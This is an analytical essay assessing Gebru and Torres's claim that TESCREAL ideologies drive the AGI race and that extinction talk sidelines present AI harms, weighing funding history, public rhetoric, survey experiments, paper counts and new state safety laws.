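The case that these ideologies started the race is the strongest of the three. The usual rival explanations don't fit 2010 well, because AGI offered no obvious profits, governments were not competing to build it, and deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, had not yet had its breakthrough. The Dartmouth proposal explains where the ambition came from, but not why anyone funded it again after decades of disappointment. Thiel and Tallinn took AGI seriously when few other investors did. Transhumanists also had a particular reason to want it. As Torres explained in Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), people could delegate re-engineering humanity to a superintelligent AI.

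People who fear AGI can speed up the race by funding a safer competitor. Tallinn said he invested to make the companies more careful, but his money also helped them exist. He saw this problem himself, saying of one such investment that it was great to have something focused on safety but that "this is proliferation".

But much of the technology came from outside these ideologies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio worked on neural networks for decades, and Gebru says that neither belonged to the bundle. She describes a "merger" in the 2010s between deep-learning researchers and people in the bundle. Torres remembers how hard it once was to persuade Hinton and Bengio to think about superintelligence at all. In 2017, researchers mostly at Google, outside DeepMind, introduced the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots. Hardware mattered too. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Sara Hooker's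 argument that deep learning revived largely because chips good at parallel processing happened to be available, which Hooker calls a "hardware lottery".

Without the TESCREAL ideologies, companies would probably still have built large language models, perhaps some years later. But they might not have called their goal AGI, and people might not have founded companies solely to build it. This supports part of Torres's claim that AGI would hardly be a topic today without the ideologies, but it doesn't show that there would have been no race.

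### Do they keep it going?

FTX's collapse in November 2022 provides a rough test, because the race lost one of its largest funders with ties to effective altruism almost overnight. Fortune (2022) reported that the leaders of FTX's charitable fund had resigned and expected most of its current grants to go unpaid. If the race had depended on such money, it should have slowed. Instead, OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, and the product gained 100 million users in two months. Anthropic found other investors, and FTX's bankruptcy estate eventually sold most of its stake in the company for $884 million to repay creditors, according to Longterm Wiki.

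Later investments were far larger than the early gifts. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* records Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in 2023, twenty times what FTX had put into Anthropic. In 2025, SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion that valued OpenAI at $300 billion. It was the largest round any private technology start-up had ever raised. Investors who put in that much expect a return, whether or not they believe in a posthuman future.

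Competition between states is another motive that doesn't depend on the bundle. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the argument before criticizing it. On this argument, a country, usually the United States, should race because powerful AI could give the winner a "decisive strategic advantage", and because a rival, usually China, is racing or soon will be. Without the rival, there would be no urgency. Gebru and Torres could point out that Bostrom popularized the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence*. That is a sign of influence, but governments would want better weapons than their enemies even without Bostrom.

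Torres can reply that investors supply the money but founders choose what to spend it on. The 2025 round was explicitly meant to fund AGI research. People with roots in these movements still hold important jobs. Fortune noted ties between effective altruism and a fair number of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, helped write Anthropic's pilot risk report. Such people can affect which projects a company pursues and how cautiously. But a leader who lost interest in AGI would now have to explain this to shareholders, and competitors would continue pursuing it. Gebru herself told the Truthdig audience that today's systems rest on "very old ideas", among them imperialism, the centralization of power and "maximizing profit".

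### The case that companies make in public

Companies also have to explain why they should be allowed to build AGI, and the bundle's language is easy to find in their explanations. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* treats AGI as a fiction about the future that attracts investment now, and quotes descriptions of it in "quasi-divine terms". Kurzweil, for example, predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. Altman has promised "unlimited intelligence and energy before the decade is out".

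*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines a different rhetorical device, the suggestion that AGI is inevitable. A 2024 essay by Altman begins with people learning "how to melt sand" and make it into computer chips, and ends with machines that can create ever more capable AI. Starting the story with sand makes AI look like the natural result of thousands of years of progress. Readers can easily forget that particular firms chose to build it with money from particular investors. If AGI seems inevitable, readers may also see no need to ask who gave those firms the authority to build it.

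This textual analysis can show how the essays try to persuade people but not how many they have persuaded. The idea of inevitable progress is much older than the bundle. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* connects it with technological determinism, the belief that technology is the main cause of social change, as when someone credits the printing press alone for the spread of literacy. According to the paper, AI executives add that such change is always good and that technology solves problems better than anything else can. Transhumanism is then one expression of a broader faith in technology. The ideologies supply some of the industry's public case, but an executive could make most of that case without them.

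### Criticizing the goal without the history

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues offer a different explanation for why AGI became such an obvious goal. They use the term "goal lottery" for the way researchers adopt goals because of incentives, circumstances or luck, even when the goals have too little scientific or social merit. For example, researchers chase top benchmark scores because these bring money and prestige, though the scores are a poor guide to how well a model works in practice. OpenAI's definition of AGI is another example. It refers to "economically valuable work", which turns a difficult question about what society needs into one about money.

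They cite Gebru and Torres among other work on the field's motives and incentives. One of the 16 authors, Jacob Metcalf, co-edited the special issue in which the TESCREAL paper appeared. But their argument doesn't depend on any claim about eugenics. They want researchers to set specific goals, pursue several approaches at once and include more disciplines and communities in these decisions. These recommendations are close to Gebru and Torres's own, but someone who thinks the TESCREAL bundle doesn't exist could accept all of them.

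### Is AGI still an imagined system?

In 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Whether they count as AGI depends on the definition. Today's models meet part of Pennachin and Goertzel's definition, since they solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of different domains", but the definition also requires software to have its own "worries" and "feelings". The textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig asked for a universal algorithm that can learn and act in any environment, which nobody has.

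A machine that will abolish death and fill the universe with posthumans is still "imagined", but a general system that can do difficult intellectual work no longer is. This weakens the case that ideology explains the race to build AGI. In 2010 a person needed unusual beliefs to bet on AGI, whereas a company can now do so because its last model worked and customers paid for it. The argument about testing has become more urgent, however, because more than a billion people use AI, much of it in systems with no defined task.

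## Does talk of existential risk shut out people whom AI already harms?

Gebru and Torres argue that the race to build AGI harms marginalized people, and that talk of human extinction helps companies avoid accountability for this harm. They say such talk distracts the public from present harms, such as biased decisions, exploited labour and environmental damage, and draws money and talent away from work on them. They also say it lets companies avoid accountability by defining "safety" in a way that leaves those harms out, and that it discounts what the affected people know. Each of these four charges needs its own evidence. A survey of what worries the public, for instance, can't show who gets funding.

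### Kenyan data workers and a translation company

According to Globaia, the paper cites a 2023 report in Time that workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI's filters. The workers said the job left them "mentally scarred". At the Truthdig event, Gebru mentioned another Kenyan, who had filtered ChatGPT's outputs and said five months of the work had damaged his mental state so badly that he lost his family.

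The ideologies may explain why the work exists. Companies trained chatbots on much of the internet partly because they wanted general systems. Those chatbots produce hate speech, so people have to read hate speech to make them safe, which nobody has to do for a program that only reads breast scans. But the ideologies don't explain the wage. Companies can pay $1.32 an hour where people have few better offers, and social media firms were already sending disturbing posts to moderators in low-wage countries before ChatGPT. Companies can also sell sex chatbots without believing in a posthuman future. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) describes a Kenyan man who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for a data-labelling company, then started a second job as the human behind AI sex bots.

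Extinction talk probably did not keep these workers out of the debate either. Gebru and two colleagues complained in Noema's *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that exploited labour was not central to discussions of ethical AI. They were criticising people who already worked on present harms. The neglect seems to have continued. Among the conference papers that *Whose Safety?* analysed, only 58 of the 4,226 on AI ethics were mainly about labour and data work.

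Lesan AI is a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages. Its chief technology officer reported that investors walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the large companies' models performed poorly in those languages. In a 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, Gebru said that potential investors told Lesan and similar small companies to close after Meta announced No Language Left Behind, a single model for translating 200 languages, 55 of them African. She said that customers told the companies to come back when they covered more languages, and that people at OpenAI and elsewhere warned them that they would soon go out of business and had better sell their data. Gebru's institute, DAIR, is a partner of Lesan, according to DAIR's *Language tech without data theft*, so she is not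 a neutral witness.

Lesan's story fits the paper's argument less well than it first appears to. No Language Left Behind only translated, so it was closer to the well-scoped systems that Gebru and Torres recommend than to AGI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was a well-known sceptic about AGI. Investors often leave a small company when a much larger one enters its market, and a customer who needs ten languages has an ordinary reason to prefer one supplier. Another AI Now Institute piece explains the industry's new interest in African languages with the advice to "follow the money". The ideologies may add an expectation that one general model will soon do everything, which can make a small company look likely to fail even while its product is better. Gebru's remedy is also partly commercial. She wants such companies to form a federation that shares data and offers customers a single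 interface.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Some prominent people have used the risk of extinction to dismiss other problems. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, asked about the risks Gebru had written about, called the possibility that digital intelligence will replace us "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Tegmark's remark is true, but it is no help in deciding how to divide time between a harm that is happening and one that may never happen.

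Experiments can test whether the public follows their example. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content rather than tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was, or how large its impact would be.

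The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. One result in the critics' favor came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and there was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

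This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias. But the participants thought about present harms because the researchers asked them to. Newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time, and nobody prompts them to consider every problem. Talk of extinction could therefore displace present harms from the agenda without changing anyone's opinion of them. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) notes that existential risk was under discussion at the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. That shows the subject had reached the agenda, but not that it had displaced anything else.

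Warnings about extinction may not even hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that such warnings have not mobilized people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They find that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, even people who mainly fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

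### Money and talent

*Whose Safety?* offers some evidence about where researchers put their effort. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 a year, or from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 a year, but their share stayed between 5 and 7 per cent.

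The share of ethics papers did not fall across the ten conferences combined, which suggests that safety research did not grow by taking researchers from ethics. At the seven technical conferences, however, the share had fallen to 4.2 per cent by 2025, and ethics research might have grown faster without competition from safety. Paper counts are also a poor measure of funding, because a philosopher's essay costs far less than an experiment on a large model.

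The safety movement recruits deliberately. *Whose Safety?* draws on Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who describe AI safety as an "epistemic community" whose members share beliefs, methods and funders. The community grew through career advice, web forums, forecasting and prize competitions as well as research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual community outside the universities. According to Globaia, effective altruism's career-advice organization lists technical AI safety research and AI governance as its top causes.

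But recruiting people into AI safety takes them away from work on AI's present harms only if they would otherwise have done that work. An effective altruist who now works on AI safety might well have chosen global poverty or pandemics instead, and perhaps never considered auditing facial recognition. In that case the main losers would be people who need malaria nets, not people whom AI already harms. The charge is more plausible inside AI companies, where a fixed budget for "responsible" work may have to cover both existential risk and present harms.

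### Who decides what counts as safety?

On the simplest account, AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so a biased hiring program would be a safety problem. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find this account appealing but argue that it fits poorly with how safety researchers and organizations talk about their field.

The companies' own safety frameworks are narrower still. They specify which dangerous abilities in a model would oblige the company to add safeguards or stop. *Whose Safety?* reports that they concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no threshold for discrimination, so a model could systematically disadvantage Black people who apply for housing or jobs without triggering either response. NVIDIA's framework, however, covers "unlawful discrimination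 at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

Leaving discrimination out of a framework doesn't prove that a company is evading accountability, because the company can deal with it in other policies and many countries already have laws against it. Gebru and Torres would also have to show that somebody would have held the company to account if it had talked less about extinction. And if companies hoped that talk of extinction would keep regulators away, it has partly backfired, because it has helped to produce new legal duties.

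California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, The Paypers reported in November 2026. Illinois has passed a similar law and will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. All three laws mainly address catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and none will raise workers' wages in Nairobi. *Whose Safety?* cites the California and New York laws as signs that political attention has shifted away from harms to the public.

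The European Union has acted on a present harm by banning AI "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. But the amendment that introduced it also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review explained in July 2026. Those duties address biased decisions more directly than anything in the three American laws. Fear of extinction probably did not cause the delay, because the amendment was part of a drive to simplify rules for business.

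The American states can also regulate discrimination in separate laws, so this comparison doesn't show which harms lawmakers care about most. It does suggest that lawmakers can act quickly on a present harm when it is vivid and almost nobody defends it, but that they act more slowly on rules that would cost many employers money.

### What affected people know

The philosopher Miranda Fricker distinguishes two kinds of "epistemic injustice", in which someone is wronged as a knower. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives a speaker too little credence because of prejudice. An AI researcher would commit it by doubting a data worker's account of trauma because the worker is poor and Kenyan. In hermeneutical injustice, people struggle to understand or explain an experience for which their society lacks a concept, usually because people like them had little part in shaping its concepts. Fricker's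 best-known example is women who suffered sexual harassment before the term existed.

Gebru and Torres's complaint is largely about power. Jaiswal summarizes it under the headings "Evading accountability" and "Co-opting safety". Other writers frame the problem in terms of knowledge. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call for "a commitment to epistemic justice" in the development of future AI. *Whose Safety?* relies instead on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were humanity itself.

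Hinton's dismissal of Gebru's concerns is not a clear case of testimonial injustice. He said that another danger was greater, not that her findings were false, and people can rank dangers differently without prejudice against the person who reports them. Hermeneutical injustice, the other kind, fits better. *Whose Safety?* lists papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training, both meant to make models behave better, harm racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. A filter that wrongly flags someone's dialect as abuse is a safety measure that has caused harm, yet the researchers who documented such harms framed and published them as ethics rather than safety.

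The pattern is similar across the whole sample. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race in their abstracts and none names Black communities. Among the safety papers, 94 per cent use automated metrics and about 1 per cent study people, while about 10 per cent of ethics papers do. This is partly because the classification put most work on social bias in language models under ethics. To allow for that, *Whose Safety?* also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their field, and found that only 3 described the racial harm in safety terms.

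These numbers support the charge that safety research neglects what affected people know, but they don't show that extinction talk is the cause. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Most of the rest were about how models work inside, how to make them misbehave, or how to train them to behave better. A habit of testing models rather than studying people would explain the neglect at least as well as a preoccupation with extinction. But the sample leaves out company reports and preprints, where research on catastrophe may be more common. Ethics researchers do better, but they still named Black communities in only 77 papers, fewer than 2 per cent of theirs.

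Safety researchers could still learn about such harms by working with ethics researchers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, drawn from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences. Among authors with at least two papers, 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. The separation looks milder when indirect links are counted. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the field labels were shuffled at random.

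The study can't show why the two groups work separately. Safety researchers may look down on ethics, ethics researchers may not want to work with people they associate with eugenics, or the two groups may go to different conferences.

### Can people work on both?

Safety researchers reply that nobody has to choose between addressing existential risk and addressing present harms. Roytburg and Miller suggest that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help auditors find bias, and that ethics researchers' methods for involving the public in design could help safety researchers decide which human values a system should follow. *Views on AI aren't binary* argues that dividing people in AI into two camps misrepresents their views. Roytburg and Miller's data partly support this, because 51 per cent of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

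Many people who warn about extinction are also outside the TESCREAL bundle, and Gebru counts Yoshua Bengio among them. She attributed his change of mind to a conversation with Tegmark, but that doesn't show he was wrong to worry.

Even if talk of existential risk shuts people out, the risk could still be real. If only rich people owned telescopes, an asteroid they spotted would still be on its way, and it would hit everyone else too. This argument supports research on extinction, but it doesn't excuse a company for underpaying the people who label its data.

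Critics answer that somebody has to choose which problems come first, and that whoever chooses is exercising power even when the problems are real. *Whose Safety?* argues that whoever defines "catastrophe" decides whose suffering counts as one. Slavery and colonialism were catastrophes for the people who endured them, though humanity survived. A definition that requires a threat to the whole species excludes such harms, however many people they kill. This objection applies whether or not the people who chose the definition are longtermists.

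*Unsocial Intelligence* takes a similar view of AGI itself. Calling a machine "intelligent" partly means approving of what it does, so deciding which kinds of intelligence to build is a political choice as well as a technical one. If only large companies promote their visions of AGI, whose values win will depend on power, whether or not anyone else has agreed to them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues therefore want these decisions to be made in democratic and participatory ways. But they name Gebru and Torres among the sceptics who risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. People who want AGI disagree about whether it needs a body, whether it must think like a human and whether economic value is the right measure of it. A critic who treats them all as believers in a single godlike machine will overlook those disagreements and some possible allies.

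A more democratic process would probably move present harms up the agenda. In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the two about equal in impact, so there is no reason to expect they would want research on extinction to stop.
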